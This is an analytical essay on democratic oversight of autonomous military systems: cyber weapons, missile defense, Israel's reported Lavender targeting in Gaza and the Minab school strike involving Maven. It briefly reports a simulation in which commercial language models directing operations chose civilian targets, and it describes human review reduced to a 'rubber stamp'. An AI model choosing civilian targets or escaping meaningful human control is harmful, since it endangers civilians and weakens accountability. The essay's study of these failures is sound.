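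Deeks also expects power to move within the executive, toward defense ministries and away from diplomats and government lawyers, who are less likely to understand the tools. Under President Obama, American agencies argued for weeks about whether to warn countries that hosted Islamic State's computer services before the United States sabotaged those services. A system that responds in five seconds would leave no time for that debate. Yet Deeks sees an opportunity too. Because programmers must write legal and political limits into the system before anyone uses it, the State Department could have time to help set them, which it seldom has for battlefield decisions. The outcome depends on whether the military lets other agencies take part at that stage.

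Much of Deeks's concern rests on the idea that cyber exchanges escalate, for which the evidence is thinner. Scholars she cites have seen little escalation so far. A state often lacks a suitable tool when it wants to retaliate, and leaders tend to hold back. Deeks answers that autonomous systems would find targets faster and act without the hesitation that has kept past exchanges small. She has no actual case to cite and relies partly on an analogy with stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another before people can step in. The analogy makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

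### Can a president delegate the start of a war?

In 2024, Deeks asked whether a president who authorizes such a system has delegated the decision to go to war to a machine. She told UVA Law, in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, that the question grew out of her work on delegation to people. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without asking them first. It is unsettled how far Congress can limit such delegations, or whether it can at least require presidents to report them.

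She warns that delegation can weaken civilian command, that the delegate may not act as the president intended, and that outsiders may be unable to tell who decided. Her longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, identifies gaps in what Congress, and even presidents, know about the delegations already in force. A new president could inherit the standing order in the September example without knowing about it.

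One could argue that a machine is not a delegate, because the president makes the decision by approving a rule and the software carries it out, much as a naval mine does. This is convincing for a narrow rule, such as an instruction to disable one named server if it sends one known piece of code. It is much less convincing when the software must work out who is attacking, choose among targets and estimate the damage. Deeks's 2020 article uses the scholar Tim McFarland's definition, under which a system is autonomous to the extent that people cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. The more autonomous a system is in this sense, the less the president can have decided in advance.

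A committee could ask officials whether, when they authorized the system, they could have listed its targets and the likely effects of hitting them. The officials in the example could have listed the data center but not the grid.

The president's recognized power to repel sudden attacks covers some automated operations. Deeks accepts that software limited to repelling intruders inside American networks is unlikely to infringe on the powers of Congress. She does not extend this view to tools that leave those networks, even in self-defense, because they carry a greater risk of error and escalation.

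Deeks writes in a brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) that a mistaken use of force by an AI system would probably violate international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognized excuse. She recommends that leaders give clear instructions about what force they may delegate, and that states not replace people with machines that are no more accurate. She also notes that an enemy may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

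### What the Pentagon must already report

Congress has legislated on military cyber operations in more detail than one might expect from Deeks's general argument. Most of these rules require notice to the "congressional defense committees", which are the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

| Rule | What it covers | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 395 of Title 10 | Sensitive military cyber operations | Defense committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
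| Section 396 of Title 10 | Use of an approved cyber weapon | Defense committees | Within 48 hours after the use |
| Section 484 of Title 10 | Offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations | Defense committees | Every quarter |
| Section 1642 of the 2019 NDAA | Responses to cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran | Defense committees, plus the intelligence and foreign affairs committees once a year | Within 48 hours, then quarterly and yearly |
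| Covert-action law | Operations abroad that the United States does not intend to acknowledge | Intelligence committees, or eight senior members in extraordinary cases | Normally before the operation |

Section 1642 comes closest to advance approval. If the president and the secretary of defense determine that one of the four countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks, they may order Cyber Command to take proportional action to disrupt it. Deeks reads the section as a narrow authorization of force that may also limit autonomy, because officials must first know who the attacker is. The section would not cover software that struck back at any intruder. The safeguard could still fail if officials misidentified the attacker, for example because another country imitated one of the four.

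Congress widened this authority in 2022. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the president may order a response to a campaign by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure. The president must first determine that a campaign exists, so a person makes at least one decision. But the text does not require a new determination for each response, so a single finding might cover everything the software did over the next six months.

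The 48-hour notice requirement would apply to the September incident. Under the U.S. Code, a "sensitive" operation can be offensive or defensive. It must be intended to affect a foreign country or terrorist group with which the United States is not openly in hostilities, and it must carry a significant risk, such as political retaliation. A harmful result satisfies the risk condition even if planners expected no harm, so the blackout would bring the operation under the rule. A separate U.S. Code rule on cyber weapons might also apply. It requires the Pentagon to report each quarter on its legal reviews of such weapons, and an attentive committee might have learned of the tool earlier from those reports.

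But the 48 hours start when the operation ends. Congress could receive notice of the American response two days after B's missiles had landed, and neither 48-hour rule requires the Pentagon to report the March standing order. The definition also has a gap, because if the software had accidentally damaged computers in a neutral country, officials might argue that they never "intended" an effect there.

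The president must approve covert action in a written finding and normally report that finding to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. Traditional military activities are exempt from this requirement, and in 2018 Congress classified secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The intelligence committees could therefore learn of an implant in advance if the CIA controlled it, while a different set of committees could learn of the same implant afterwards if Cyber Command did.

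Even committees with a right to these reports have struggled to see the policy behind them. In August 2018, the month section 1642 became law, President Trump replaced Obama's rules for approving offensive cyber operations with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The secret new rules apparently let military commanders make far more of the decisions and gave other agencies less say. Members of Congress fought for months to read the memorandum before the White House showed it to them in early 2020, Deeks recounts. For more than a year, Congress was receiving notices about operations without knowing who was allowed to approve them. This was an ordinary dispute over secrecy, which officials could have ended at any time by giving Congress the memorandum.

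### Stuxnet

The best-known cyber operation with a large degree of autonomy is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not steer the worm once it was inside and had to write the decision to attack into its code. The worm spread from computer to computer, looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and only then changed the speed of the centrifuges, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It also infected many computers outside Iran but did little harm there because those systems did not match its target.

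An engineering paper quoted by Deeks calls Stuxnet "autonomous" and "goal-oriented", while other scholars have described it as a human-supervised deployment. Both descriptions are fair, because people chose the target, studied it for a long time and decided when to release the worm, but did not approve each of its later steps.

What Congress knew is uncertain. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) state in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no congressional committee received a briefing before the attack. Their only source is a 2012 book by the journalist David Sanger, and the United States has never officially acknowledged the operation. If it was a covert action, the president had a legal duty to inform the intelligence committees or, at minimum, the eight senior members, and any such briefing would have been secret. The public learned about the operation from journalists,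 but that does not show that Congress was uninformed.

However much officials told the committees, the worm's autonomy did not prevent them from saying more, because an operation that takes years to prepare leaves plenty of time for a briefing. The September example is a harder case because the planners would not know in advance which attack they were answering.

### A notice within 72 hours of authorization

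Malik and colleagues propose to move the notice from the operation to the authorization. The duty would apply when a state authorizes an offensive system that can begin cyber operations without a person's approval of each one, and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours, the government would have to tell a legislative body with access to secrets three things:

- that it has established internally who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment
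- that it has assessed whether the expected harm is proportionate
- which targets the system may attack and what collateral damage is foreseeable

The underlying intelligence would stay with the executive. The oversight body would later publish a censored summary.

A government could meet such a duty with a notice that contains no useful information. The authors would therefore let legislators question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the system. They argue that officials can easily write a misleading summary, but that several people will find it hard to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. If the government failed to give notice, a separate duty to report would follow. The authors admit that nobody has tested this mechanism, and that research on Congress predicts legislators will neglect such laborious inquiries. They hope a dated notice will give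 members a reason to start one.

To find out who could receive the notice, they scored oversight bodies in six democracies on five features, including legal access to secrets, the power to compel evidence and a mandate over cyber operations. Five of the six had access to secrets in some form and could meet in private. But most of the laws that grant this access also keep the bodies away from current operations, which are what a notice about a newly authorized weapon would concern.

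| Oversight body | Could it receive the notice under current law? |
|---|---|
| United States: congressional intelligence committees | Yes for covert action, but not for operations under military authority |
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | No. It can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | No. The law excludes past, present and proposed operations |
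| France: parliamentary intelligence delegation | No. The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Doubtful. It oversees three intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No. It has no legal right to secret briefings |

The authors did the scoring themselves, then repeated it with three runs of a language model. The runs gave the same answer on 30 of 36 judgments and also indicated that only the American committees could receive the notice. They matched the authors' scores exactly only 53 percent of the time, mostly because the authors scored more generously. The finding about current operations is firmer than the scores, since anyone can check it against the statutes.

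The paper bases its remedy on a Canadian rule. A Canadian minister can block a review of a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and must lift the block when the operation ends. The paper proposes adding a duty to give the legislature the authorization at the start, so that it would have the record during the operation even if it could not yet investigate.

The proposal's account of American law is incomplete. It contrasts the 48-hour notice for strikes on named people with only a quarterly briefing on cyber operations, and so overlooks the two 48-hour rules in sections 395 and 396. Two of its three case studies are Russian and Chinese operations, which reveal little about how notice would work in a democracy. An executive could also avoid the duty to give notice by never making the internal finding that triggers it. To prevent this, the proposal would tie the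 duty to the authorization itself.

A more serious gap is that the proposal exempts purely defensive tools. The software in the September example was part of the air base's defenses, and its owners would surely have called it defensive. Deeks's line between tools that stay inside a state's own network and tools that leave it would be a better trigger, because it depends on what the tool can do and not on its label. With that change, the committees would have learned of the standing order in March, which current American law would not have ensured, and would have had six months to ask what else the data center controlled.

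### Golden Dome and the missing minutes

Missile defense is the hardest case for requiring a person, let alone a legislature, to approve force beforehand. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a national missile defense system, now called Golden Dome. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could destroy a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning.

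Intercepting a missile while its engines are still burning leaves almost no time for a decision. Suppose an intercontinental missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 50 seconds to detect and track it, and the nearest interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. Officials then have 30 seconds to understand the warning, decide and send the order. They could require a person's approval, but that person would be doing little more than trusting the computer's assessment. An automatic response would at least make it clear that the computer was making the decision.

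The case for automation is also strongest in missile defense. Stopping an incoming missile clearly falls under the power to repel sudden attacks, a delay could lead to the destruction of a city, and the interceptor destroys an uncrewed weapon. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) discusses bills to keep AI out of decisions about a much more destructive act, launching nuclear weapons.

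An interceptor can also start a conflict. Early in its flight, a missile's destination is uncertain, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a weapon. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner because they thought they were defending themselves. Other countries launch about 100 rockets into orbit each year. If the software were always switched on and mistook 1 percent of them for attacks, it would destroy a peaceful rocket about once a year, quite possibly over the territory of the country that launched it. That country might believe the United States was disabling its missiles before a war.

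The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defenses of bases, ships and vehicles from senior review. The exemption does not extend to defending a whole country, so a national missile defense whose interceptors fired without human approval would apparently need the review.

Congress has more leverage over Golden Dome than over a secret piece of software, because it has to fund a very large number of visible objects every year and can attach conditions to the money. It cannot approve individual shots, but it can examine the firing rules before the interceptors are in orbit: whether automatic fire is available at all times or only in a crisis, how the software excludes launches that other countries have announced, and who may change the threshold. Deeks suggests similar limits for cyber tools, such as a list of permitted adversaries, built-in stops on escalation and a requirement that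 the effects be reversible. The reversibility requirement would not work for missile defense, because an interception destroys the rocket.

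## Lavender in Gaza: review after the strike when targets number in the thousands

Congress can examine a missile shield's firing rules before anyone launches an interceptor, but a strike can still be wrong even when the rules are good. Israeli law adds a check after the strike. In December 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court held that judges may review the army's killing of suspected militants, which American courts have refused to do. The Israeli court also required an independent investigation after each attack.

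The judges reviewed a fairly small program. By the petitioners' count, it had killed nearly 300 militants and about 150 bystanders in five years. In April 2024, journalists reported that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using software this way. If the reporting is roughly right, the army could choose and bomb targets far faster than anyone could investigate the results.

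### What the Israeli court required

In *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), the government argued that combat decisions belong to the executive and that judges should stay out. Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the court's president, rejected that argument in the main opinion. He reasoned that the case concerned the right to life and depended on legal questions, such as when a civilian loses protection from attack and how much harm to bystanders is excessive. Judges would decide what the law allowed without telling the army how to fight.

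Barak neither banned targeted killing nor approved it in general. He treated members of militant groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and he set conditions for attacking them:

- The army must have verified information about the person's identity and activities, and must check carefully if it has doubts.
- It must not kill someone it could arrest without undue danger to soldiers or civilians.
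- The expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military advantage.
- After the attack, an independent investigation must establish whether the army identified the right person and what happened. In some cases the state should compensate innocent victims.

The last condition can take years to meet. In July 2002, an Israeli jet dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him and more than a dozen civilians. In 2008, the government appointed a commission to examine the strike, and it reported in 2011. It found the harm to civilians disproportionate, blamed poor intelligence about who was nearby, and recommended no criminal charges. The inquiry took three years even though the commission already knew who the target was and who had approved the attack.

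### What journalists reported about Lavender

In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pseudonym. He proposed a machine that would produce thousands of potential targets in wartime, removing the human bottleneck in both finding and approving them. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *Lavender* that such a machine existed. +972 Magazine, which published the investigation with its sister site Local Call, said the account came from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham did not name.

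The officers said the program used photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to learn what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of these characteristics they shared. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) noted that the program's training examples also included some civil defense workers. A program trained on them could learn to treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy.

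Human Rights Watch (2024) says Lavender probably uses positive unlabeled learning, in which programmers give the software examples of suspected militants but no confirmed examples of civilians. The 2021 book mentions warning signs such as belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These signs are unreliable in a war because people who flee their homes also change phones and addresses.

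Officers, not the software, chose the score above which someone became a potential target. The law of war requires an army to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, so by choosing that score, the officers decided how much doubt the army would accept about tens of thousands of people at once.

Abraham's sources also said the army knew that the program was right about 90 percent of the time. This must mean that about 90 percent of the people it marked were militants, because a 10 percent error rate across Gaza's population of over two million would have produced a list several times longer than 37,000. On that reading, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

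In the early weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source described human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check could reveal that the program had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male rescue worker or a man who had inherited a militant's old phone.

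Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a marked man arrived at a particular place, often his family home. For junior militants, the army reportedly accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians per target, and it often used unguided bombs because it did not want to use expensive ones on unimportant men. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed these practices. The limit on civilian deaths was a policy choice, and the software helped the army apply it to many more targets.

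### The army's account and what is known since

In its first statement, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF said it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF (2024) gave a fuller description that June and last updated it in October 2026. This description differs from the officers' version at nearly every step.

| | Abraham's sources | IDF |
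|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people as suspected militants | A database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence |
| Use of its output | Officers could adopt its lists without checking the reasons | Nobody may identify a target on the strength of the database alone |
| Review | About 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst identifies the target, an intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike |
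| Civilian harm | Up to 15 or 20 deaths accepted for a junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike, never by category |

The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their likely association with a militant group, and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch, which drew attention to the talk, believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Rating people this way is prediction even if, as the army could reply, the tool only produced leads for analysts.

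Some other points are now fairly well established. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly did. The IDF acknowledges that a related program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests buildings for analysts to investigate. According to IEMed (2025), a third system, the strike planner Fire Factory, was first used in combat during operations against Gaza in 2021. An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from these systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same reporting, senior officers debated whether the recommendations were getting enough scrutiny.

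The claims about 20-second reviews, the error rate and the limits on civilian deaths rest on anonymous testimony, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The IDF has described its procedures publicly but has not published figures on how long reviewers took or how many suggestions they rejected.

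In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) offers a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts: the IDF describes what the tools were designed for and how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. He notes that the army's replies did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also concludes that the tools became an "accelerant" for collective revenge, but the public evidence for that motive is much weaker than the evidence of haste.

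Even in the IDF's version, the army's procedures may conflict with the 2006 judgment. They allow it to target anyone it identifies as a member of an organized armed group, but Barak required verified information about what a person was doing as well as who he was. A score for likely membership provides little information about someone's activities, so an analyst would have to establish those separately, which takes time.

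### How long review would take

Reviewing 37,000 names would have taken the army about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each.

| Time per name | Total work | 10 analysts, 10 hours a day | 100 analysts, 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 days | About 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 370 days | 37 days |

Spending an hour on each name was therefore possible. A large army could assign 100 analysts to the work and finish in just over five weeks, but that was too slow for a fast bombing campaign. If Abraham's sources are right, someone decided that the review was not worth the delay. That is an ordinary command decision, and an investigator could ask who made it.

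The Israeli Air Force announced that it had dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 targets an hour. Elliott estimated that ten military lawyers were on duty to review targets at any one time, a figure he considered generous. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, working without a break. The number of lawyers is a guess, and nobody outside the army knows how many of the 3,600 targets came from software or had been approved before the war.

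Investigating each strike afterwards would take far longer than approving it. If each inquiry took 200 hours, which is five weeks' work for one person and very quick by the standard of the Shehadeh commission, the 3,600 targets of those first 100 hours would require 720,000 hours. A staff of 100 investigators would need almost three and a half years to cover about four days of bombing, and they would be working in a war zone where witnesses had fled and buildings had collapsed.

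The IDF told The Guardian that "exceptional incidents" undergo thorough examination. This is a narrower promise than an investigation after every targeted killing, and it depends on someone noticing that an incident was exceptional. If the army bombs a man who was on the list by mistake, and the strike kills no more bystanders than the rules allow, its records may list him as a dead militant, with nothing to examine. The Israeli court might not apply its 2006 condition to every strike in a full-scale war, since the judges had individual operations in mind. Without such a condition, though, the army is less likely to discover mistaken identity than any other error.

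A random sample would be more practical. If investigators examined 400 strikes chosen by chance and the true error rate was 10 percent, their estimate would normally fall within three percentage points of it. At 200 hours per strike, the work would take the same 100 people 20 weeks. A court or a parliament could then estimate how often the army killed the wrong person, but a particular family would still not know whether their son was one of the mistakes. Giving families that answer was part of the purpose of the 2006 judgment.

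Investigators could also start with the few decisions that governed all the strikes: the choice of training examples, the threshold, the permission to adopt the lists and the limits on civilian deaths. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that systems of this kind split responsibility among software designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians, so that none of them is fully responsible for the result. Abraham told Democracy Now! that AI-based warfare "allows people to escape accountability". Their worry applies better to individual strikes, where an analyst can blame the score and a programmer can blame the analyst, than to the general decisions. Somebody with authority set a civilian limit and somebody let officers rely on the lists. An inquiry with access to the army's orders could probably identify them, though secrecy is the main obstacle.

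### What human approval proves

An approval shows that a named person accepted a recommendation at a certain time, but not what that person knew, whether anyone expected a refusal, or whether a refusal would have had any effect.

Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine even when they have good reason not to. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with a total of more than 500 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark. They had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer.

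The robot's advice was random, but when it contradicted participants' identifications, they reversed them in roughly six or seven cases out of ten. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to slightly better than chance after it. The participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers, and the task was hard by design, so the exact figures may not apply to a targeting cell. But an analyst with 20 seconds and little information is also working under uncertainty and, unlike the participants, may never form an independent opinion before seeing the machine's output.

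Training may reduce overreliance on AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then revise their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more likely to trust AI too much than no course would.

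Automation bias matters more when the advice is bad, and the quality of advice depends on which product an army buys. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three commercial language models direct operations in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 picked an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 picked 0.90. No human reviewed the choices, and newer models have replaced both, so the results provide little evidence about current systems. They illustrate how a procurement office's choice of model could raise or lower the number of errors a reviewer has to catch.

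Congress heard the same concern in September 2026, at a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that does not write laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted the military to test systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them.

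Other witnesses doubted that investigators could reconstruct a decision later. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said it can be difficult to work out how a complex statistical system produced a given recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the American military, which uses Maven for similar work, has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to an attack on civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved.

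The gap she described already exists. When asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether the military had used AI, according to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If that answer was accurate, an investigator could not have begun to ask what the software recommended or how long anyone looked at the recommendation. Targeting software can easily log each review and its outcome. If the log showed that a unit had rejected almost nothing from a list with a known error rate of 10 percent, the unit would need to explain why.

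### Hurried judgments without software

Defenders of these tools argue that critics compare them with a careful human process that seldom exists in war. No algorithm chose the target when the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter. Commanders may examine an informant's tip or an analyst's hunch no more closely than a software's score. Software can at least show which sources agree. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

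Cox, a former military lawyer, made this case more specifically in a reply to Elliott's article. He wrote that commanders often attack without a lawyer's review, especially in large-scale combat, and that this does not make their culture too permissive. He rejected Elliott's view that the staff who identify targets should work separately from those who plan the strikes, arguing that close cooperation protects civilians. He also warned against basing conclusions on anonymous sources, because readers cannot judge their knowledge or motives.

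Cox is right that a missing legal review does not by itself prove recklessness, and his warning about the sources is fair. He also wrote that he had examined thousands of target files and that his objections had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. He could do this because he had the files, enough time to read them and commanders who listened.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the September hearing that AI should not be blamed for every problem. It can help verify intelligence or detect changes in satellite images, and it operates within limits that people set, including how many civilian deaths they will accept. He asked how much data the Pentagon was collecting on the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such data, nobody can say whether software makes more mistakes than people do. Abraham's sources gave an error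 rate for Lavender, but no comparable figure exists for the older, slower process the army had used for senior commanders.

The comparison between Lavender and human analysts also has to include scale. Before October 2023, according to Meyer's summary of the reporting, the army assassinated only senior operatives and assessed each of them thoroughly. Analysts working by hand could have made worse judgments than Lavender, but they could not have scored almost everyone in Gaza. If one in ten identifications were wrong, a list of 50 names would contain about 5 errors, and a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700.

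People can sometimes exercise judgment even when they must decide quickly. The commission opened its hearing with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, whose patrol came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had less time than Lavender's reviewers reportedly had, but he could see the person he was about to kill, and his order was enough to keep his soldiers from shooting.

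## The Minab school strike: many small decisions and an unpublished investigation

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been in the American military's intelligence records for years. Those records still described it as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, long after it had become a school. By contrast, Lavender's reviewers in Gaza reportedly took about 20 seconds to judge a person whom software had just put on a list.

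By early December, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor published its investigation. Officials who worked on the investigation told reporters that many small decisions had led to the strike. Some involved artificial intelligence, but several of the most important did not.

### What is known, and from whom

There is little doubt that American missiles hit the school. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and videos that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the time of the attacks on the base next door. The Intercept (2026) reported that the research group Bellingcat had identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. A preliminary military assessment also found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by The Public's Radio.

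The explanation of how it happened is less certain. Most of it comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources were anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said they could share only part of what they knew. Their account is detailed and fits the satellite evidence. But outsiders cannot check what they left out, and military officials may prefer to blame a contractor's software or a politician's staff cuts.

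The death toll is also uncertain. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in April Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Iranian officials have said more than 175. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that United Nations investigators attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day. Of those, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab, consistent with the prosecutor's total.

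### A record nobody corrected

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported Amnesty International's finding that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

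The base remained active. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 image showing people in front of the school, and new gates and two probable new guard positions at the military compound. An analyst who glanced at the whole site would have been right that most of it was a working base. The mistake was to keep treating the school building as part of that base.

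At least one American analyst noticed the changes. Bloomberg's sources said that the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. For almost seven years, the notes therefore remained where the people choosing targets might not see them. It is not publicly known whether anyone was responsible for transferring such notes to the main database.

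There may have been later warnings too. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If that is correct, they took a known risk, which is different from making a mistake about the building because they never received the 2019 note. The Pentagon's investigators presumably know whether commanders received such warnings.

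### Maven and the first day's targets

The base would have been what the military calls a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades and scrutinized by military lawyers. People normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

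In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The command's staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users plan strikes in one program. The school's uncorrected record went into Maven with those of other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Investigators told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

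American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Analysts had examined many of the targets long before, but the pace of the attack still indicates how much material reached the final reviewers at once. Just Security puts the number of targets at ten times what the military could process before Maven.

Rechecking every target was feasible. If comparing a recent image with an old one and searching the internet for the address took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. The government chose when the war would start, so it could probably have allowed a day for these checks, although planners might have feared that a delay would give Iran time to prepare.

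According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff apparently thought Maven was doing this check for them and would flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The sources said it was not clear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that checking the intelligence for flaws was not the company's job, that others were responsible for the data, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

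Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts supported part of this reply, saying that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that military users often understand a tool differently from how the contract defines it. Palantir was well placed to notice such a misunderstanding because some of its employees, including former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. But their job is to keep the software running, and nobody has shown that they knew what the command's staff expected.

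After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The company could evidently build the check, but this does not prove that it had earlier promised to. American rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence. After *Hencely*, a court would probably look first at what the Pentagon had ordered, and on the available evidence it had not ordered this check.

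Language models also had a role in Maven, though a less certain one. Anthropic's Claude partly powered the American version of the software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents. No public evidence connects Claude with the choice of the school.

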